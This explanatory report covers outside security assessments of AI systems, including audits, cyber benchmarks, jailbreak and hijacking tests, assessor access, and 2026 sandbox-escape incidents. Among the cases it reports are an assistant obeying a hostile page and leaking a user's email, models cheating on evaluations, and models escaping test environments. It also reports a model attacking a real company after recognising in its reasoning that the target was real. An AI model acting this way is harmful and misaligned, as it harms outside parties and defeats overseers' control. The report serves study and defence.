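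Consultants next compare the design with the code and settings that are meant to implement it. In WhatsApp's Private Inference, two high-severity flaws had the same cause. Attestation gives the user's phone a fingerprint of the server's software, but the server also loaded some settings and hardware descriptions that the fingerprint did not cover. Someone who controlled the host machine could have altered them without changing the fingerprint. Meta now restricts the settings to approved forms and checks the hardware descriptions when the server starts. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) warns that other companies' systems are likely to contain similar flaws.

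Reading code takes time, and a large system can be too much for a small team to review. Anderson and colleagues found Google's code complex and hard to navigate, partly because it mixed several programming languages.

### Testing what the review suggests

Reading may suggest that an attack is possible, but testers need a running copy of the system to show that it works. Hess and colleagues ran Meta's protected servers on genuine and deliberately altered host software. They also used fuzzing, in which a program sends large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks. For Comet, Trail of Bits built several demonstrations in which a user asked for a summary of a hostile web page and the assistant sent that user's private email to the testers' server.

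Test conditions may differ from real use. For WhatsApp, NCC Group mainly read source code and did some testing in development environments. In its report on Google, NCC Group recommends further testing of the running system to confirm that the controls work as designed. Companies also tend to test whether a system accepts correct input and neglect to test what happens when a component misbehaves. Trail of Bits thought tests with bad input would have caught many of the WhatsApp flaws.

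### Rating severity

The firm rates each finding so that the client knows what to fix first. Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately. A high-severity flaw could affect many users and have serious legal, financial or reputational consequences. An attacker must have privileged access, have complex technical knowledge or discover further weaknesses to exploit a high-difficulty flaw. NCC Group also judges impact and ease of exploitation, but combines them with other factors into a single overall risk rating.

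Both firms reported what appears to be the same flaw in WhatsApp. AMD regularly releases security fixes for its processors' firmware, the low-level software inside the chip. The WhatsApp app checked the version number the firmware reported but did not compare it with AMD's signed certificate, so an old, vulnerable version could have passed as a current one. Hess and colleagues rated the flaw high in both severity and difficulty. Bakos Lang and colleagues judged it in nearly the same way, with high impact and low exploitability, but rated it low overall. Someone comparing only the totals would see eight high-severity findings from one firm and none from the other, and might wrongly conclude that the second firm had found a much safer system.

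The firms disagreed more about another weakness. The app did not check that a server's processor was one of Meta's own, so an attacker might have used a signing key extracted from an AMD processor elsewhere. Trail of Bits rated the flaw as high severity and medium difficulty to exploit, in a scenario where the attacker was a Meta engineer. NCC Group rated it low overall and pointed out that the attacker would also have to compromise some of Meta's infrastructure. The ratings may differ because this is a serious obstacle for an outsider but a smaller one for a Meta engineer.

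The client's priorities can affect the ratings too. Trail of Bits' definition of low severity includes risks that the client has not identified as important, and Anderson and colleagues describe NCC Group's ratings as more relative than absolute.

### Reporting privately, fixing and retesting

Trail of Bits finished its main work on WhatsApp on 28 February 2025. On 4 March it gave Meta a draft report and met with the company to go through it. For each finding, the firm explained the flaw and how an attacker might benefit, then recommended an immediate repair and a longer-term improvement. The client decides whether to follow each recommendation, and may reasonably refuse. For example, Meta kept a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a known low-severity flaw. Meta said that the latest version slowed the system considerably and that it knew of no concrete way to exploit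 the flaw there.

At the retest, the firm checks the repairs and gives each finding a new status. This is a much smaller job than the original review. Hess and colleagues spent five engineer-days on it and looked only at specific areas of the code and settings. The result also depends on the date of the retest. NCC Group checked the weakness involving other people's processors on 11 April and marked it "not fixed", because Meta had only planned a remedy. When Trail of Bits checked again in May, Meta had begun to publish a record of its approved machines, and the firm marked the finding partly resolved.

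Repairs can introduce code that the assessor has not examined. Trail of Bits had found that Meta stored models in a risky file format. Meta fixed this by switching to vLLM, a different program for running models, which does not accept that format. The change removed the flaw, but users would get a program that Trail of Bits had not reviewed in February. NCC Group recorded a remaining weakness in the same area when it retested. Meta accepted this as a risk and promised further work.

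The public Google report does not mention a retest. Google said it was working on two flaws that an attacker could use to overload parts of the system. It also argued that the large number of simultaneous users already made it hard to identify anyone from the timing of their requests. NCC Group understood that Google was developing a further defence against this timing attack, but the report does not show whether Google finished any of this work.

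### Publishing the results

The WhatsApp reports appeared in late August 2025, almost six months after Meta received Trail of Bits' draft. The account of the Comet test came out in February 2026, ten months after the work. Delays like these give the client time to fix problems, but readers learn about an older version of the system.

Public summaries can make the results sound better than the detailed findings do. In its later article about WhatsApp, Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, but the full report lists two high-severity findings as only partly resolved. One is the processor weakness, and the other is that outsiders cannot rebuild the server software from published code to confirm that it matches. NCC Group's summary for Google rates the risk of overloading the system as low, but its table of findings rates two such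 flaws as medium.

Google wrote that an external auditor had "validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". Anderson and colleagues reached a favourable but narrower conclusion. They judged that the system protects users well against a dishonest employee, and that outsiders could obtain the data only if Google "as a whole organization, decides to do so". At the time of the review, nobody could check Google's servers for tampering unless Google gave them access.

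### How AI changes the work

Much of an AI assessment is ordinary software security. Trail of Bits classed 11 of its 28 WhatsApp findings as problems with cryptography and 12 as exposed or poorly checked data. A programmer can usually find the code behind such a flaw, fix it and confirm that the attack no longer works, but the model's own behaviour is harder to assess.

A model's behaviour varies with small changes of wording as well as from one run to the next. During the Comet test, correcting a few accidental spelling mistakes in a hostile page changed whether the assistant obeyed it. A fix that blocks the testers' exact wording may therefore fail against a slightly different one, so a useful retest needs many variations of the text. Trail of Bits gives no success rates for Comet, so readers cannot judge how reliable the attacks were or measure any later improvement.

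The model may also change after the test. Hurel and colleagues note that evaluators who work before a release typically receive a development checkpoint, so the public may get a somewhat different model. A developer can later retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or give it a new tool. Meta publishes fingerprints of its models and instructions, so outsiders can see when either changes, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement to find out what changed. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that allowing Meta's summariser to read images would open it to new attacks, since hostile instructions could be hidden in a picture.

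Some weaknesses have no faulty line of code to repair. Language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they are supposed to process. NCC Group therefore does not consider prompt injection a traditional vulnerability that a developer can directly remove. It considers filters and extra training helpful but not firm barriers, and advises limiting the damage a manipulated model can do. Meta took this approach when it fixed the leaking summaries. It stopped the app from making links in summaries clickable and did not try to make the model immune to planted text.

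This problem was harder for Comet, because its assistant is useful only if it can open pages and act on them. Perplexity's security lead credited Trail of Bits with helping to close the gaps before launch, but outside researchers still reported prompt injection in the browser afterwards. *Agentic Browser Security*, which Chaikin and Sahib wrote for Brave, a rival browser company, described one case. According to PPC Land, several research groups reported serious vulnerabilities between August and October 2025. Nothing published shows that these were the same flaws Trail of Bits had found. Perplexity may have blocked every attack that the firm demonstrated and still have been exposed to others of the same type.

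### What a clean report establishes

Sometimes a firm finds no vulnerabilities. NCC Group assessed Google's Confidential Space, a cloud product for protected computing, in the summer of 2022. In *Public Report*, Gazdag (2022) wrote that the firm had identified no vulnerabilities in the parts within scope "during the allotted testing time". This finding does not cover the excluded parts, or what the team might have found with more time. It also applies only to the version tested that summer. By spring 2025 Google had added support for a different maker's processors and an independent attestation service, and NCC Group's *Public Report* on the newer version describes a new assessment.

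When skilled testers find no flaws, easily discovered flaws are less likely to exist. This evidence is stronger if the testers had source code and several months than if they had a customer account and a week. Readers of a clean report therefore need to know the scope, effort and access to judge how strong the evidence is.

The two WhatsApp reviews give some idea of how much one competent team can miss. The firms examined the same system in the same half-year, but their lists of findings overlap only partly. NCC Group found unnecessary network connections through which private data could have escaped, and Trail of Bits found the unchecked hardware descriptions. Neither finding has an obvious counterpart in the other firm's list. Some of the difference may come from changes to the code between the reviews, or from problems that one firm noticed but did not list separately. Even so, Meta would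 have known about fewer flaws if it had hired only one firm. Hess and colleagues caution readers not to treat their findings as a complete list, partly because such work often relies on information from the client.

### The lack of public reports on weight security

Outside firms have published very little about how well developers guard their weights. None of these four assessments tested whether an intruder could copy a leading developer's main model. Trail of Bits' WhatsApp review came closest, since its threat model included a leak of proprietary weights, but none of its 28 findings is about weight theft. Readers cannot tell whether the consultants looked hard for a way to steal the weights or spent their time on users' messages, the main concern. The weights were also a poor test case because the model that wrote the summaries was a version of Llama that anyone could already download,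 and only the model that checked the summaries was private to Meta.

Developers keep such work secret because a detailed account of where the weights are and how the defences failed would help a thief. They also have less to gain from publishing it than Meta did when it asked Trail of Bits to release its WhatsApp report. Meta needed outsiders to believe a promise it had made to users, and a developer makes no comparable promise to its customers about the weights. A developer could still publish the firm's name, the dates, the scope and effort, and the number of findings at each severity with the share repaired, without describing any flaw.

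## What firms measure in the model itself

Assessors test a foundation model both as a possible attacker, usually with its safeguards off, and as a target, with the safeguards on.

### Tasks for a model that attacks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player must find hidden text (the flag) inside a practice system. Security specialists have long held such competitions, so assessors had a ready supply of tasks. Scoring is easy because the model either submits the right text or fails. AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, they cover skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its original code.

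A real intrusion takes many steps, and the attacker has to recover when one of them fails. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks but found them too simple and unrealistic, with little of the monitoring that a real attacker would face. AISI then began to build its own cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for attack and defence exercises. One, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step break-in at a company. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Assessors can count the steps a model completes as well as the runs it finishes, so they can distinguish a model that fails at once from one that nearly reaches the end.

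In vulnerability-research tests, the model looks for flaws in software or writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. Some tests start from a known flaw. In ExploitBench, for example, the model receives a vulnerability and must develop a complete exploit for it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Irregular's more open-ended FrontierCyber suite gives the model a current, off-the-shelf product and a security objective that the testers can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route. A success may therefore involve a zero-day, which Irregular must then report to the people who can fix it.

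### Why the same model can get different scores

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and may help the model keep track of a long job. Booz Allen, a US consultancy and defence contractor, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap between it and the other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. The company also uses the results to argue for faster American work on AI for attack and defence, which is the kind of work it sells. The effect of the harness is still a good reason to distrust any ranking of models that doesn't describe the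 tools they had.

Results also depend on the computing budget. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use, and early in 2026 AISI and Irregular found that recent models show their abilities only when the cap is large. AISI later reported that raising the caps changed how difficult a task the models could solve and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest range, described below, in all 12 attempts, but the fastest attempt took more than five hours, so the model would have scored zero under a five-hour limit.

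Readers also need to know how many attempts the model had and how the tester combined the results. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each independent try, its average success rate is 20 percent, but its chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries is 89 percent. The second figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the first when a failure would set off an alarm and may leave the attacker only one chance.

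### How Irregular rates difficulty

A success rate means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were. The people who write a task can label it easy or hard, but another author may use those words differently. Testers can also hold a competition and count how many people solve the task, but this is expensive, and the results depend on who enters. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes an alternative that the firm developed for its own use, called Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities and Exploits (SOLVE).

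SOLVE rates a complete task, including the information and hints that the player receives. It does not rate a flaw by itself, because the same flaw may be easy to exploit with the source code and a hint but very hard without them. An evaluator who already knows the solution answers a set of questions about four things:

- how hard the code is to read and analyse
- how complicated the vulnerabilities are
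- how hard it is to write a working exploit
- how much specialist knowledge the task requires

Each of these gets a score from 0 to 10. The scores are combined with a "smooth maximum", which keeps the total close to the score of the hardest part. With a plain average, a task with simple code and a very difficult exploit would look moderate. Irregular considers tasks below 4 suitable for a newcomer to security research, tasks from 4 to 6.9 for an experienced researcher, and tasks from 7 to 8.9 for an expert. Tasks that score 9 or above usually require the best people in the field.

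Irregular checked the SOLVE scoring system against 16 tasks from a 2023 Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one task. The scores accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in how many teams solved each task and 72 percent of the variation in how quickly the first team did so (both on logarithmic scales). Each of these measures accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the other, so no rating system could be expected to do much better. The result is decent, but Irregular chose and scored the tasks itself, and there were only 16. Different experts may also give the same task different scores.

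Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the system from single tasks to whole operations by adding four abilities: gathering intelligence, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. The evaluator splits an operation into steps and scores each ability separately at each step, except planning, which gets one score for the whole operation. Two scores *a* and *b* within a step combine as ln(eᵃ + eᵇ − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. A step that scores 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden therefore gets 3.2 overall, and two scores of 3.0 combine to 3.7. The evaluator combines the step scores with the same formula, extended to more terms, and then adds a fifth of the planning score.

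Irregular tried this on a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. No step scored above 3.4, which is within a newcomer's range, but the whole operation scored 5.4. Planning contributed less than one point, and the rest of the increase came from the number of steps. A model that can do each step separately may therefore still fail to complete the operation.

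Irregular reports that unnamed "leading frontier AI labs" used SOLVE for 18 months before the extension came out. SOLVE expresses difficulty in terms of human skill, though Irregular concedes that what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model.

### Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and they hire outside firms to supply part of the evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results of the firm's work with OpenAI on that model and compares them with results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

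| Suite | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 tasks | Attack current software and hardware | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, easy | | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out attacks with many stages | 27% average | 59% average |
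| Atomic Challenges, network attack | Attack a simulated network | 94% average | 100% average |
| Atomic Challenges, vulnerability research | Find and exploit flaws | 85% average | 100% average |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Avoid defences | 51% average | 52% average |

GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, in the part of a common browser that runs web programs, and in an up-to-date mobile device. The database flaw could let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, so an attacker would need another flaw to get past that layer on an ordinary user's browser.

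The difficulty labels did not predict these models' results well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a slightly larger share of the hard tasks than of the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Irregular had to predict the difficulties because an evaluator cannot give a SOLVE score to a task whose solution depends on a flaw nobody has found. The predictions may have been wrong, or different tasks may be hard for models than for people. Either way, the claim that a model solves hard tasks is weaker than it appears.

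Evasion is the other exception to the general improvement. GPT-6 Astra became much better at breaking in but no better at avoiding defences, at least on a small set of tasks. A company that watches its network closely could therefore have a good chance of catching an attack by this model. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

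### How fast the scores have risen

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about 50% of the time on average, up from roughly 10% two years earlier.

AISI also measures time horizons. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length of task at which a model still succeeds with a given reliability, such as 80 percent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the November rate the length would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the February rate almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI limited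 each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so these estimates may understate what the models could do with more tokens.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's later results are hard to compare because the ranges differ, but they show how quickly models have progressed through them.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
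| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not completed | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly completed | Not reported | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | 12 of 12 |

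The figures for the newer Mythos version come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and The Decoder describes GPT-5.6 Sol's near-completion of The Last Ones. With only ten attempts, luck could easily explain the difference between two successes and three, or even between three and six. The change on Zero Energy, from no successes to success every time, is much too large to be explained by luck.

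### What the Zero Energy result means

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months, and AISI expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

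GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both carried out what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits of the test. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching for and responding to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no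 login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

The lack of defenders seems a more important limitation than the head start. RAND estimated that even amateurs have a fair chance of tricking staff into helping them, so attackers can often gain a first foothold. Staying unnoticed for the 15 hours that followed might be much harder, especially given Irregular's results for evasion. AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting from a foothold separately in the next version.

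AISI regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or more time could reveal further abilities. The results also support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI applies that rating if a model can either produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not beat fully hardened targets is compatible with the rating, since either ability is enough and the two organizations ran different tests. Irregular mainly tested individual products, while AISI tested a whole network, in which an attacker can combine several smaller weaknesses.

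### Testing whether people can misuse a model

A model this capable needs safeguards that prevent misuse. To test them, testers write a set of requests that the model should refuse, send them plainly and then in disguise, and count how many get a useful answer. They also need to include harmless requests, because otherwise a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score. An input that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. The most serious is a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, so an attacker has to find it only once.

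OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker will try more than once. If each try had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from those it considers higher risk.

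OpenAI also retests each model against jailbreaks that internal and external testers found in earlier rounds. This shows whether old gaps have stayed closed, but not how the model will respond to a new method. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems, so developers can no longer rely on such attacks requiring patience and skill.

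Hijacking tests, like Trail of Bits' work on Comet, measure how well an agent resists hostile text in what it reads. Testers give the agent an ordinary task, put the text in a web page, email or document, and record whether the agent does what the attacker wants. They should also record what it did, because sending someone's password to a stranger is far worse than producing a misleading summary. An agent can pass by refusing to read anything unfamiliar, so testers need to check that it still finishes the task.

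### What CAISI and AISI found in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the two government bodies had found in their products, and AISI published its own account of the collaborations.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a browser and a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to learn how the system worked, and CAISI then tested the released product. It found two new conventional vulnerabilities. Other protections at first seemed to make them harmless, but CAISI combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

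A team that tested only the software, or only the model's response to hostile text, could have missed this attack or rated each part as minor. This is a strong reason for security engineers and AI specialists to work on the same assessment.

AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It had far more access than a customer, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the monitoring model that decides what to block. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

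Anthropic gave both bodies access to prototypes of the classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of its Claude models. The testers found the prototypes vulnerable to prompt injection, requests disguised by encoding or other means, and universal jailbreaks. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. The access helped because testers who can see which layer stopped an attack can work on that layer directly, while customers see only a refusal.

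### Tests that become too easy

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0 percent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The original tasks may have been easier. The model's training data may also have included the older vulnerabilities and discussions of them, which is less likely for vulnerabilities that are a few months old.

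Assessors can replace old tasks with harder ones, but good tasks are slow to make, as Zero Energy shows. FrontierCyber partly avoids this problem because its targets are real products whose makers keep repairing them. But its tasks change over time, so only scores from the same snapshot are comparable. Irregular therefore tested both OpenAI models on one snapshot.

Failures can be hard to interpret too. The Decoder points out that a low score on a cyber range may mean either that the model lacks hacking skills or that it cannot sustain a plan over a long attack. The difference affects forecasts, because a model that lacks only planning might improve suddenly with a better harness.

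### Models that notice or cheat

As the Safety Report warned, a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside an isolated environment on its research platform to see what it could learn. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent named the organisation, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed part of the platform's research history. The experiment showed that agents can find plenty of clues to who is assessing them, and that removing the assessor's name from the instructions is not enough to conceal it. It did not show an agent changing its behaviour to affect a score.

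Cheating is better documented, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it meets the scoring rule without doing what the task was meant to measure, for example by finding an answer the testers left behind. This can make the model look more skilled than it is. But much of a good hacker's work is looking for unexpected shortcuts, so testers may disagree about which ones count as cheating.

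Testers deal with this by reading the transcript, the record of everything the agent did, but a run of many hours produces more text than anyone can easily check. AISI has released software called Transect to help evaluators follow an agent's work and find the parts worth reading closely. A published success rate is more trustworthy if the assessor also reports how many transcripts people read and what they excluded.

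### What a score says about harm

Harm depends on more than a model's capability. Someone must also want to attack, have access to the model, get past its safeguards and choose a target whose defences fail. The same capability helps defenders, who can use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

Events in 2026 did not follow the scores closely. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses used were new. The attackers had combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally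 resold access to commercial ones. Even the models that reached real companies' systems during tests that summer mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

So far, AI appears to have made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, while the most impressive test results involve new kinds of attack. Assessors who test only the hardest tasks may miss the more immediate danger from weaker models that anyone can run without a developer's safeguards. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned, however, that open models might not repeat the sudden improvements of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

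## Giving assessors access, and containing the tests

An assessor who can only send requests to a model will miss weaknesses that are visible in its weights, training data or internal safeguards. The developer can give the assessor more access, but each outside firm adds staff, laptops and passwords that an attacker may target if they cannot get into the developer's network. The tests can also cause harm directly. In 2026, several models being tested without their usual safeguards broke into the systems of unrelated companies.

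### What each tier of access allows

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper on access for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They use three tiers of access, following a scale that Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed in January 2026.

With *black-box access*, the assessor sends requests, sees the answers and receives only basic documentation. This is enough for simple checks and for finding some vulnerabilities. But an assessor can try only a limited number of inputs, and the choice of inputs can bias the result. The assessor may also misjudge why the model gave an answer. For example, a model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill or because its refusal training interferes, and the assessor may be unable to tell which from the answers alone.

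*Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the model's workings. The assessor may see the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, change how the next token is selected, or retrain the model on new data. The developer also shares more about the training, the safeguards and the results of earlier tests. This helps the assessor draw out abilities that ordinary requests would not reveal.

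*White-box access* gives the assessor full access to the model, including its weights, architecture, training data and activations (the values that pass through the network as it produces an answer). The assessor also receives the developer's internal findings and security design. Hurel and colleagues think this tier probably gives the most accurate picture of a model's risks.

Each tier covers several kinds of access, so two assessors in the same tier may pose different risks. Retraining a model counts as grey-box access, yet it lets the assessor change how the model behaves, which an assessor with white-box access cannot do if they can only read the weights. A contract that specifies only "grey-box access" therefore leaves open much of what the assessor may do.

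Developers and assessors also disagree about how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "sufficient access" but does not define the term. According to Hurel and colleagues, some companies are open, while others give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

### How an assessor can become a way in

One of the best-known leaks of model weights began with research access. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In a less serious case, a contractor that helped fine-tune Anthropic's models left a folder of working instructions open to anyone. Business Insider, which reported the lapse, found no evidence of misuse, but an intruder could have used a forgotten folder like this for months.

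The RUSI framework covers only closed models. It came out of three workshops in late 2025 and draws on 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means the access helps only indirectly. A dash means they saw no link.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Use in real attacks | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
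|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
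| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and network connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Every kind of access carries some risk. Even black-box access allows some distillation. The power to change a model is the most dangerous, with four "high" ratings. Hurel and colleagues place test data and results among the least risky kinds of access overall, but the matrix rates accidental exposure of this material as high. A firm's test results may list weaknesses that the developer has not yet repaired.

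The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical because companies disclose few incidents. They want assessors and developers to collect evidence from real assessments and revise the matrix as they learn more.

Most of the controls Hurel and colleagues propose are familiar from ordinary computer security. The developer can keep the weights in a protected environment from which the assessor cannot export anything, require hardware security keys, and issue credentials that expire automatically. Both sides can log and review the assessor's sessions, screen staff, and check that access has ended once the job is done. Contracts can require the assessing firm to destroy data afterwards, report breaches, and pass a check of its own security before it gets access. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible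 for all the technical controls and treat nearly everything else as a joint duty.

They also argue that assessors should ask only for the access each test needs. This limits the damage if someone breaks into the firm, but it may hinder the work, because an assessor who notices something unexpected may need data that the agreement doesn't cover. There should be a quick way to ask for more.

For the longer term, Hurel and colleagues propose common terms for access, shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending it, and a way for companies to pool what they learn from incidents. When they wrote, they knew of no shared international standard for any of this.

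The framework in Hurel and colleagues' May 2026 paper concentrates on human attackers and human mistakes, and largely sets aside the possibility that the model itself might misbehave. They therefore saw no link between the tools and network connections given to an assessor and the use of a model in real attacks. By early August, the public knew of several models that had used such connections to attack outsiders during tests, without any human adversary.

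### A flaw that let models out

The incidents disclosed that summer looked alike from outside, but the models reached the internet in different ways.

| Tester | How models reached the internet | Known scale | Effect on outsiders | First disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By exploiting an unknown flaw in an isolated environment | Several models | Access to Hugging Face's production systems | 21 July |
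| Anthropic, with Irregular | Through a connection left open by mistake | Six of 141,006 runs, plus a case found later | Access to three organisations' production systems, and another system in the later case | 30 July |
| AISI | With AISI's permission | 10 of 122 runs | Attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code, with no resulting harm found | 4 August |

OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its models escaped through a zero-day vulnerability and then reached Hugging Face, according to the summary in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

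This cause is the hardest to remove, because testers cannot repair a flaw they do not know about. A model that can find zero-days in browsers and databases may also find them in the software that confines it. In March 2026, UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark for whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which they run. Testers can use such a benchmark to find known weaknesses in advance, but a strong model may still discover new ones. Testers therefore need several independent barriers and an alarm that works when one of them fails.

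### A connection left open by mistake

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber evaluations. It stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents, all connected with environments that Irregular had provided. Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and about one in 23,500 of them led to a break-in.

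In each case the instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and concedes that either could have caught it. Checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs while the tests ran, would have revealed the problem sooner.

The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7 in four of the six runs. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's address. When Claude could not reach the invented company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

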